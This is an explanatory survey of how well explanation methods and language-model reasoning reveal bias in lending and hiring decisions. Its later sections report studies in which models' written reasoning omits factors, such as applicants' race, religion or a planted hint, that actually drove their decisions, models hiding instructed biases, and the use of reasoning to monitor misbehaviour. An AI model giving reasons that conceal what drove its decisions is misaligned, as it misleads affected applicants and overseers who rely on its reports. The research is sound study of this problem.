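Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker proposal has the advantage of not depending on her being right.

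### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Rudin wrote before tabular foundation models arrived. Developers pretrain these models on huge numbers of tables, many of them synthetic. A lender can then give the model past cases as examples, and it predicts new ones with no further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a study of the best-known family, found some interpretable structure inside the models but reports that understanding of how they compute predictions is very limited.

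On one large health dataset, the best foundation model was barely more accurate than models that are easy to explain. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods for identifying people who had already had a heart attack, using survey answers from 442,067 Americans. The best foundation model had an AUC of 0.8440, compared with 0.8405 for logistic regression and 0.8430 for the explainable boosting machine, an additive model of the kind Caruana's team used. The explainable boosting machine scored the 88,413 people in the test set in 0.1 seconds, while the foundation model took about 19 minutes. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Removing two inputs that reflected an earlier diagnosis or scan lowered every method's AUC by about 0.05.

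Results on credit data give less support to Rudin's view. Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the foundation model TabPFN-3 would rank them correctly 76.4% of the time on average, compared with 75.0% for CatBoost (boosted trees) and 71.5% for logistic regression. The gap between TabPFN-3 and logistic regression could be worth a lot of money to a large lender. However, TabPFN-3 underpredicted the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression had almost no tendency to predict too high or too low.

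The benchmark included no explainable boosting machine, so it is unclear how much of the gap on the credit data would remain with one. Logistic regression is a weak stand-in for interpretable models in general, since an additive model beat it by 0.03 on the readmission data.

The broadest comparison is TabArena (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91% and a lead of 200 points means about 76%. The best deep learning methods matched or beat boosted trees once the researchers had tuned each method and combined several versions of it. Foundation models did best on the smaller datasets.

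Foundation models have since moved ahead. In *Thinking in Depth* (2026), the top model has a rating of 1,742, compared with 1,468 for CatBoost and 1,033 for linear models. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the model's developer, places its strongest version first in all five TabArena rankings. *TabAbax* (2026), which compares 99 methods, gives the earlier TabPFN-3 a rating of 1,626, against 1,476 for the best version of RealMLP, a conventional neural network. Ratings from different rankings aren't comparable.

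These results are more consistent with the heart study than they seem. Elo counts wins and ignores margins, so a model that won every comparison by 0.001 would have a huge rating. An interpretable model can therefore lose most comparisons and still perform almost as well. The lender can only find out how large the difference is by testing both kinds of model on its own applicants, which Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

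### Equally accurate models that reject different people

Rudin's Rashomon set has a second consequence, called model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains that models with the same accuracy can differ in their predictions for individuals and for groups.

Suppose the lender has 100 applicants from each group and approves 60 from group A and 42 from group B. A second model, which uses rent payments instead of postcode, makes the same decisions except that it refuses six members of group A whom the first model approved and approves six members of group B whom the first refused. If five of the six applicants in each set would repay, both models approve 102 loans with the same number of defaults and are equally accurate. But the second model approves 54% of group A and 48% of group B, which raises the ratio of group B's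 approval rate to group A's from 0.70 to 0.89.

This also limits what people who are refused a loan can learn from an explanation. "Your postcode counted against you" may accurately describe the first model, but it leaves out that the lender could have picked an equally good model that would have approved the loan.

Multiplicity matters in law because of how a US disparate-impact case proceeds. The plaintiff shows that a practice affects groups differently. The defendant answers that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, one that serves the need equally well with a smaller disparity. (In credit, the CFPB's 2026 rule now stands in the way of such a claim.)

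*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model usually exists. A company can almost certainly find one with some effort, unless it already has the least discriminatory of its equally accurate models. Finding the least discriminatory one is much harder. Laufer and colleagues prove that searching for a model with less disparity at a given level of performance is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They also argue that this is unlikely to prevent such searches from succeeding in practice. When they generated alternative models at random, some had smaller disparities on new data, sometimes without performing worse.

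Switching to another type of model may not be enough to remove bias. In the heart study, a single cut-off identified about 75% of the women who had had heart attacks and 89% of the men. The explainable boosting machine and XGBoost, a less readable method, had almost the same average gap (12.8 and 12.7 percentage points). Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced the gap to 4.3 points by deleting every term that involved sex. Some gap remained because other inputs were acting as proxies. Editing the graphs and also adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced it to 1.0.

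The readable model showed where the gap came from, but the gap could be repaired without that model. Separate cut-offs for men and women brought XGBoost's gap down to 1.1 points. Both repairs treat men and women differently, which a lender might not be allowed to do. They also widened the difference in how often a positive result was correct, from 3.8 to 7.0 points, as expected from Chouldechova's equation.

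### Why an outsider cannot run the search

An outsider can measure the lender's approval gap from a list of decisions and applicants' groups, but needs much more data to show that the lender could have avoided it. The outsider needs past applicants' inputs and repayment records to build a rival model, and outcomes to show that it is as accurate as the lender's. Outcomes are missing for applicants the lender refused, and Laufer and colleagues point out that they can take years to appear even for borrowers.

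Even an outsider who obtained all of this during a lawsuit would have trouble proving the point. Laufer and colleagues show that, as long as no two applicants are identical, someone can always construct a rule with perfect accuracy on one dataset and no disparity on another. The rule could approve exactly those past borrowers who repaid, and then approve the same share of each group among recent applicants. It would meet both criteria but be useless for new applicants. Developers guard against this by testing on data they set aside, but a court has no such data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court would have to judge whether a proposed alternative is reasonable, partly by comparing its complexity with the original's, since simpler models tend to hold up better on new cases.

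The lender has none of these difficulties while it is developing its model. It has the records, it can set some aside for testing, and it is probably training dozens of candidates anyway. Some legal scholars therefore want the company to have the duty to search.

If the scorecard were published, an applicant could work out anyone's score by hand, but still could not build and test a rival scorecard, because they would not have the records of past applications and repayments.

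## Tests of explanation methods on biased models

If the lender keeps a complex model, its staff and applicants have to rely on post-hoc explanations. Researchers have tested whether these explanations reveal bias and whether they serve some groups worse than others.

### How Shapley values explain one refusal

Suppose the model uses only income and postcode, and gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.50 or more. The average score is 0.50 and an applicant from South scores 0.35, so a feature attribution has to divide the difference of −0.15 between the two inputs.

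Shapley values do this by revealing the inputs one at a time. While an input is hidden, the method fills it in with values from other applicants and averages the resulting scores. In this case, the average is 0.60 with only income known, 0.30 with only postcode known, and 0.35 with both known. The contribution of each input depends on which comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
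|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25 |
| Postcode first | 0.35 − 0.30 = +0.05 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Average | +0.075 | −0.225 |

The two averages add up to −0.15, as they should. For a model with M inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is any set of the other inputs, and v(S) is the average score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The number of sets doubles with every extra input, so software such as the SHAP package uses shortcuts or estimates.

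The applicant learns that her income raised her score a little and her postcode lowered it a lot. She doesn't learn that postcode is a proxy, because group membership isn't an input. Someone from group A who lives in South on the same income would get the same numbers. She also can't tell from the numbers that group B fares worse, because they explain only her score.

An auditor who knows everyone's group can learn more from the explanations. Suppose the two groups are the same size and incomes are similar in both postcodes. Postcode's share then averages +0.20 in North and −0.20 in South. Since 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in North, the share averages +0.12 for group A and −0.12 for group B.

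The group data are essential here. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves a version of this point for a different type of explanation, based on logical rules. If the background knowledge doesn't mention the protected characteristic, the method can't identify any input as a proxy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) therefore looks for proxies by measuring how closely each input is related to group membership. It also notes that several inputs can act as a proxy together even if none does alone. An auditor who checks one input at a time could miss such a proxy.

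### How counterfactual explanations work

A counterfactual explanation comes from a search for the smallest change that would have led to approval. In the standard form given by Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, the search looks for an altered application x′ that minimises

(penalty for missing the desired decision) + λ × (distance between x and x′)

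where x is the real application and λ sets how much the size of the change matters. Someone also has to decide how to measure distance and which inputs the search may alter.

For the applicant from South, a North address would raise the score from 0.35 to 0.85. Suppose an extra £6,000 a year of income would raise it to 0.50. Few people can move house to get a loan, so the lender might sensibly exclude postcode from the search. It would then tell the applicant that the loan would have been approved with £6,000 more income. This is true and fairly practical, but it hides that someone in North with the applicant's present income would have been approved.

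A counterfactual can expose bias directly if changing only the protected characteristic reverses the decision. That test can't work on the lender's model, which doesn't take the protected characteristic as an input.

### Whether attributions reveal bias

In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2019) made an early case for using attributions to find bias. They had no access to COMPAS, so they trained a model to predict its risk ratings from public data, including race. The average size of race's SHAP value was 0.05, and it fell to 0.01 when they shuffled race among the defendants. Race also tended to count in favour of white defendants and against black defendants, including among those with the same recorded outcome.

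The test detected a racial difference, but Jain and colleagues also treated a negligible SHAP value for race as equivalent to demographic parity, meaning equal rates of favourable results in each group. Deck and colleagues cite this as an example of a common mistake, because popular methods such as SHAP and LIME don't account for correlations between race and its proxies. If the groups have different base rates, a model may even need to use the protected characteristic to achieve demographic parity.

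COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, most of them missing from the public data, so the mimic may have attributed the effects of those missing factors to race. The test shows that COMPAS ratings differed by race among people with otherwise similar public records. This is useful to know, but it is closer to a comparison of outcomes than to an explanation of how COMPAS works.

*FairLint-DL* (2026), which describes a tool for finding bias in neural networks, reports a test on the Adult dataset of US incomes. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but one racial group's rate of favourable predictions was 0.564 times the other's, far below the four-fifths benchmark. This is probably because other features acted as proxies for race. Anyone who judged the network by the SHAP value for race would probably have passed it. The tool trains the network it examines, so these numbers don't describe any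 model in use.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes a notion of equal treatment based on how all the features relate to the protected characteristic, instead of on that characteristic's own Shapley value. This seems a better use of attributions, though it again requires data on group membership.

Alikhademi and colleagues compared four explanation tools on the COMPAS data in 2021. None had a feature for examining sensitive attributes or for spotting problems in how developers had prepared the data. Only IBM's AI Explainability 360 covered differences in accuracy between groups. The checklist used in the comparison recorded only whether a tool had each feature, so it doesn't show whether the features worked.

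Acting on attributions can also do harm. Some developers use LIME or SHAP to detect whether a model relies on a protected characteristic and then remove that input. Proxies for it remain, and the model may become less fair, as with college admission tests. Deck and colleagues also give the example of hate speech, where the language varies with the group targeted, so a detector that ignores the target may work best for the majority.

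### Faults that nobody is looking for

Explanations can also be wrong about the model without anyone intending it. LIME explains a decision by making many slightly altered copies of the application, running the model on them, and fitting a simple formula to the results. In *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) describe a model that accepts majority members who score above 5 on some feature but requires minority members to score above 6. LIME put the cut-off close to 5 for everyone, which was roughly right for the majority but hid the stricter rule for the minority. A rejected minority member with a score of 5.5 would be told, in effect, that 5.5 was enough.

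The most thorough test of whether explanations reveal unsuspected faults used images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a misleading cue to pictures and trained models on them. In one case, they put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty, and the model relied on the tag instead of the bones. They then compared explanations of these faulty models with those of sound ones.

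When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, heat maps highlighted it. But the maps also highlighted the tag for models that ignored it. On a scale where 1 means a map matches a perfect picture of the tag's influence, maps for dog-breed models scored 0.71 to 0.88 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 when it didn't. No method reliably revealed a blurred background, even to someone looking for it. When the images being explained did not contain the cue, the methods gave no clear warning that anything was wrong.

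The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed model. Those who didn't know about the possible cues did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw. Explanations did make them more cautious, lowering the median rating from 4 out of 5 to 3.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a paper from later in 2022, disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different way to score explanation methods and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues. Neither result automatically transfers to tables of loan applications, where an auditor can list every input but has difficulty knowing which ones to suspect.

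### Comparing the explanations of similar applicants

In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) compare explanations across groups. They match each applicant with someone from the other group who has the same recorded outcome and similar financial features. They calculate a feature attribution for each person and measure the distance between the two attributions, from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for exactly opposite ones. They use the term "hidden bias" for cases where both people get the same decision but their attributions differ.

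They report that about 90% of people in German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 borrowers, fell into this category under three methods designed to make outcomes fairer, compared with 68% under a model with no fairness method. Training a model to give matched applicants similar attributions cut the figure to 17%. On US mortgage data from 2024, the same training reduced the average distance to 0.26, from between 0.36 and 0.40.

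One reason to treat the 90% figure with caution is that the matched applicants may not be very similar. Popoola and Sheppard list the features they match on for German Credit, which include the size and length of the loan but not savings or credit history. Even if a model treated men and women identically, a man with large savings and a woman with none would get different attributions. Comparing pairs of applicants of the same sex would show how much of the distance between attributions has nothing to do with sex.

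Second, the three "outcome-fair" models weren't especially fair in their outcomes. One common measure is the largest gap between men and women in either the true positive or the false positive rate. It was 0.21 without any fairness method, and 0.34, 0.18 and 0.21 with the three methods. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that do have equal error rates. Matching applicants and comparing their explanations still seems promising, but the result depends heavily on who chooses the matching features.

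### Gaps in explanation quality

An explanation method that works well on average may still work worse for one group. Two teams measured this in 2022.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked at fidelity, which here means how often a simple explanatory model gives the same answer as the original. (This is weaker than faithfulness, because two models can agree for different reasons.) They compared the average fidelity of LIME with its fidelity for the worst-served group. The shortfalls, in percentage points, were:

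| Data | Groups | Original is logistic regression | Original is a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students passing the bar exam | Race | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Incomes (Adult) | Sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Deaths in intensive care | Sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The problem was severe in one case, noticeable in another and minor in the rest. The worst-served group wasn't always the smallest. Retraining the explanations to do better on difficult cases narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets, but didn't always close them.

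These gaps matter for finding bias, because Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

apparent gap = true gap + difference in average error

The apparent gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates according to the explanatory model. Each group's average error is the amount by which the explanatory model overstates that group's approval rate. Suppose the explanatory model is a simple imitation of the lender's model that gets group A's rate right at 60% but approves 52% of group B instead of 42%. The apparent gap is then 8 points instead of 18, and the ratio between the rates rises from 0.70 to 0.87, above the four-fifths benchmark. If the average error were the same for both groups, the apparent gap would equal the true gap, however large the error.

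*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) tested six explanation methods on the German Credit, student grades and COMPAS datasets. The researchers compared several aspects of explanation quality between groups, such as whether an explanation stays the same when the input barely changes. Of 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the differences are probably real. But 11 of the 30 concerned only the number of features in the explanation, and the researchers accept that this may correctly reflect a model that uses more information about one group.

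The two studies got different results for SHAP because they used different measures. In the first, SHAP's fidelity gap was zero when it used every feature, because SHAP values always add up to the model's output and so reproduce it exactly for everyone. In the second, SHAP showed significant differences in 30% of comparisons, the second-highest share of any method. That study tested, among other things, whether the five highest-ranked features were the ones that mattered, which a correct total doesn't guarantee. In the first study, SHAP's gaps also grew when explanations used fewer features. Shorter explanations are the relevant ones for applicants, since a letter can hardly list 40 factors.

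All these gaps arose without any intent to deceive, but a developer can also make explanations look fair when the model is not.

### Gaps in the cost of recourse

Recourse is the set of changes that would turn a refusal into an approval. An explanation may describe these changes accurately for everyone even when they require more effort from one group. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) gives the usual measure of this disparity, which is the difference between groups in the average effort needed to make the easiest sufficient change.

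The lender's model could easily produce such a difference. Suppose refused applicants need £2,000 more in income to be approved if they live in North and £6,000 more if they live in South. Given the approval rates in the two postcodes, 32% of group A's refused applicants live in South, compared with 88% of group B's. On average, refused applicants therefore need about £3,300 more in group A and £5,500 more in group B.

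*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) tested a model trained on real loan data, the German Credit dataset, without the borrower's sex. Men and women with similar predicted risk still differed in how hard it would be for them to reverse a denial.

Equal approval rates don't guarantee equal recourse, since one group's refused applicants may all be just below the cut-off while the other's are far below it. Cavus and Yardimci tested whether common methods for making predictions fairer also help with recourse. They generated 3,357 counterfactuals on five datasets, four about credit and one about income, using three types of model. They measured the distance between an application and its counterfactual on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the inputs. Without a fairness method, disadvantaged applicants had to move 0.0076 further on average. Reweighting the training data, a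 standard remedy, improved approval ratios in most cases but raised this gap to 0.0121. With 20 inputs, a gap of that size means moving one input by an extra distance of about a quarter of its full range.

The increase may be partly noise. Cavus and Yardimci count the gap as zero whenever the disadvantaged group has the easier path, so random variation can raise the average but never bring it below zero. One dataset had only 14 refused applicants from the disadvantaged group.

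They recommend instead duplicating or dropping training cases near the cut-off. This improved some measures of recourse and brought approval ratios close to equality. But it overcorrected on the Adult data, where women who earned more than $50,000 became 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely as men who earned that much to get a correct prediction. The ratio had been above 0.9 before the change.

The type of model made no statistically significant difference to the recourse gap, but the search method did. The worst of the three methods picks the most similar real person whom the model approved. If the data include few people like the applicant, that person may be very different from the applicant, even when a much smaller change would be enough for approval. A method that could construct new combinations of inputs brought the gap in distance close to zero. A lender could therefore widen or narrow its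 measured recourse gap by changing the search method, without changing any decisions.

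## Tests of the reasons language models give for their decisions

A lender that used a language model to decide on loan applications would not need a separate explanation method, because the model can write out its reasons step by step before each answer. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. It can read like a loan officer's notes, with an application refused because the applicant has low savings and high debts despite a steady income.

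### Why written reasoning may not be faithful

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore affect the answer, unlike an explanation that another method calculates afterwards. But the answer also depends directly on the text of the application. An applicant's name can push the model towards a refusal and towards reasons that support it, without appearing in those reasons.

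*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Changing a step should be able to change the answer. The answer should depend on the steps, and not on a hidden factor that the steps merely justify. The steps should include every factor that was critical to the answer, and they should meet standards of good reasoning, such as logic. The last condition is odd, because a model that reasons badly and reports it accurately has given a faithful account. The condition that the steps include every critical factor matters most for discrimination.

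In an early demonstration, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the pattern never appeared in the models' reasoning, which instead consisted of arguments for whichever answer they had picked.

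Later models did somewhat better. In another experiment that Barez and colleagues review, researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers have warned that tests with planted hints may overstate the problem. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found cases without a planted hint in which the chain of thought omitted important parts of a decision.

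A language model's explanation can omit a factor that influenced its decision, such as gender. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. Gender therefore influenced the choice, but the model's explanations cited only age, traits and skills.

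Matton and colleagues measure how faithful a model's explanations are. For each factor in a question, they estimate how much changing it shifts the model's answers and how often the model's explanations cite it. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the two. A model scores well if it often cites the factors that shift its answers and rarely cites the others.

Many researchers still treat a model's chain of thought as a real account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 21.7% did this.

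### Hiring bias that returned with realistic details

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove hiring bias from language models. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still worked under more realistic conditions. They varied the names on real résumés from IT workers to suggest different races and genders, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

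The gaps in interview rates were close to zero when the models had little other context. The researchers then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 percentage points to 11. When Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had to answer only yes or no, the same kind of detail produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the main results was 12 points.

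The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. They stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed every phrase about diversity from Meta's company description, which suggests that those phrases were not the main cause.

Karvonen and Marks examined the models' stated reasons in conditions where the decisions were clearly biased. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, whose developer had trained it to reason at length. In one scenario, it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decisions on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning didn't acknowledge either factor in any of those cases.

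Karvonen and Marks suggest that how much a model's written reasoning influences its answer depends on the task. A model may need its written steps to solve a hard problem, but it can easily, in effect, reject a résumé first and then produce plausible reasons to match. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly concludes that the reasoning's influence depends on the difficulty of the task. This may also explain why *Monitoring Monitorability* is more favourable. It finds that reading a model's reasoning detects misbehaviour better than watching its actions alone, and that the most advanced models are "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". Good results on difficult tasks are weak evidence about résumé screening, where almost any candidate has some strengths and weaknesses to cite.

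### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias by changing the model's internal state instead of its instructions. Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Concepts such as gender often correspond to a direction in the space of these activations.

To find the direction for race, the researchers ran each model on invented scenarios that varied the person's race. They averaged the activations for each group and took the difference between the averages, after some rescaling. They also calculated the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. For every new résumé, they then moved the activations to the midpoint:

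v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction, v·u is how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint. Suppose résumés with Black-sounding names average 3 along the direction and those with White-sounding names average −1. The midpoint is 1, so the edit gives every résumé a value of 1 along the direction and leaves the rest of v unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender, in every layer.

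Gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, a clue that removing names would not hide. On a general knowledge test, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B lost less than half a percentage point, but Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 points and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7.

The edit applies the same formula to every candidate, unlike separate cut-offs for men and women. It covers only characteristics for which someone has found a direction, and Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders. It also requires access to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks had this access because they used four models that anyone can download, but an employer that rents a commercial model usually doesn't.

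### A search for the factors that models leave out

These experiments looked for biases that the researchers already suspected. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search so that it could also find unexpected ones. They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Their method works as follows:

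1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes factors that might affect decisions, such as religion or writing style.
2. The method discards factors that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its decisions on the original applications.
3. For each remaining factor, a language model writes two versions of an application that are meant to differ only in that factor. Another check discards factors whose versions differ in other ways.
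4. The tested model decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
5. If the two decisions differ, a language model checks whether the reasoning cites the factor as a justification. The method discards factors cited in more than 30% of these cases.
6. A statistical test, McNemar's test, determines whether the factor shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different decisions. If religion makes no difference, random flips should go equally often in each direction. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the model approves only the minority-religion version in 60 and only the majority-religion version in 30. The approval gap is 3 points, and a common form of the test gives

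(|60 − 30| − 1)² / (60 + 30) ≈ 9.3

A value this high would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. But testing many factors will produce some chance results that pass, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide that threshold by the number of factors. With 50 factors, the threshold would be 0.1%, and this result would fail.

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions. Where changing the applicant's religion changed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. A refused applicant would have received a reason that described the debts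 accurately but left out the effect of religion on the decision.

The effects that met all the criteria were:

| Task | Factor | Models affected, of seven | Favoured applicants | Size in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Gender | 5 | Women | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Race | 5 | Black candidates | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Language | 1 | Spanish speakers | 4.0 |
| Loans | Gender | 5 | Women | 1.5 to 2.8 |
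| Loans | Race or ethnicity | 2 | Minorities | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Religion | 1 | Minority religions | 3.7 |
| Loans | English proficiency | 3 | Proficient speakers | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Writing style | 2 | Formal writers | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Gender | 3 | Women | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Race or ethnicity | 4 | Minorities | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, and leave open whether a given shift is unfair. An employer might have a good reason to value Spanish, although the job description in this test didn't mention it. Preferences for women or for Black candidates are harder to defend as neutral, and might count as disparate treatment whichever group benefits. English proficiency and formal writing could also act as proxies for national origin.

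About a third of the individual effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the consistent direction of the effects across models and tasks is stronger evidence than any one estimate. The hiring task used only a software engineering job, and the preference for women might be different for nurses or chief executives.

The researchers also tested the method on biases they had deliberately given a model. The method found 34 of the 40 biases they had told the model to hide, and correctly set aside all 40 they had told it to state openly.

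A factor missing from the table may still have affected the model's decisions, because the method removes any factor that the model often cites, whatever its effect. A factor counts as cited even when the model dismisses it. In the loan task, for example, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If race affected the decision anyway, this reasoning would be more misleading than not mentioning race at all, but the method would still remove the factor.

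Other studies find preferences in different directions. In *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), ten open models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants after post-training, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that five older models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for men than for women with the same work history, education and skills. Part of that gap came from adjectives the researchers had added to the résumés, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

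Those adjectives also affected the models' written recommendations, which described women as warmer and less assertive than men. Most of that difference disappeared when Keita and colleagues accounted for the wording of the résumés. An auditor could therefore mistake a summary of the applicant's own words for a stereotype added by the model.

### Whether asking for reasons changes the decision

An unfaithful explanation might still be useful if writing it made the decision fairer. This seemed to happen in one of Karvonen and Marks's tests, where the racial gaps that appeared with Meta's company description and yes-or-no answers vanished when the models had to reason before answering. The gaps came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

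A larger comparison, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), found no reliable benefit from asking models for a rationale before their verdict. The researchers created 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore, then made 4,000 variants by adding languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities that suggested an ethnicity and gender. They ran each test with and without a request for a two- or three-sentence rationale. Overall, 18 models favoured variants that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men.

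In head-to-head comparisons, the gap between the win rates of the most and least successful groups averaged 6.5 percentage points without a rationale and 7.2 with one. When the models scored each résumé separately, the gap in how often a group's résumés got the top score rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points with a rationale. The gap shrank for some models and grew for others, and none of the tests for a consistent direction was statistically significant. The results therefore don't establish that rationales increase bias, but they give employers no reason to rely on rationales to reduce it.

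The design of such tests can also create disparities. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, made nine models choose between résumés of equal merit and got a selection ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths benchmark of 0.80. The models tended to pick whichever résumé came first, and the apparent disparity disappeared when they could declare a tie. Tan and colleagues allowed ties and tested both orders, so this problem affects their results much less. But they compared résumés that had an extra section on languages and hobbies with résumés that lacked one, and some models may simply prefer a fuller résumé.

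Longer reasoning may not make models less biased. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied how much seven models could reason before answering and found that more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. It tested cognitive biases, which are general errors of judgement, so the result is only indirect evidence about discrimination.

### Refusals that look like fairness

Many bias tests ask a language model which group best fits some description, and count a refusal to answer as fair. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Silenced Biases* that counting refusals this way can hide preferences that remain inside the model.

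Researchers asked ten open models to match people to roles, such as a strong job candidate or a healthcare scammer, by picking from ten groups. The groups differed in characteristics such as nationality, religion or race. One version of Llama 2 failed to give a usable answer more than 82% of the time. When the researchers suppressed refusals, all ten models chose some groups significantly more often than others, and some of the choices followed familiar stereotypes.

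It is sensible for a language model to refuse to say which nationality produces the most scammers, but the refusal is not evidence about how the model behaves on other tasks. A lender's model has to approve or reject every applicant, and it may never be given a question that looks sensitive enough to refuse. Himelstein and colleagues show that preferences among groups can remain in a model that refuses such questions, but not how much those preferences affect real decisions. Choosing a group from a list with no other information is very different from judging a full application.

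### What is known about newer models

Bias in hiring decisions has changed between model generations. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their names sounded Black or White. GPT-3.5, the oldest, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Every model released from 2024 onwards either favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

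That is encouraging about GPT-5.4-mini, but it may not hold with more detailed prompts, because Karvonen and Marks found gaps with detailed prompts that were absent with simple ones. Gao and colleagues also allowed only one-word answers and switched off the GPT-5 models' reasoning, so their study can't show whether newer models give more honest reasons.

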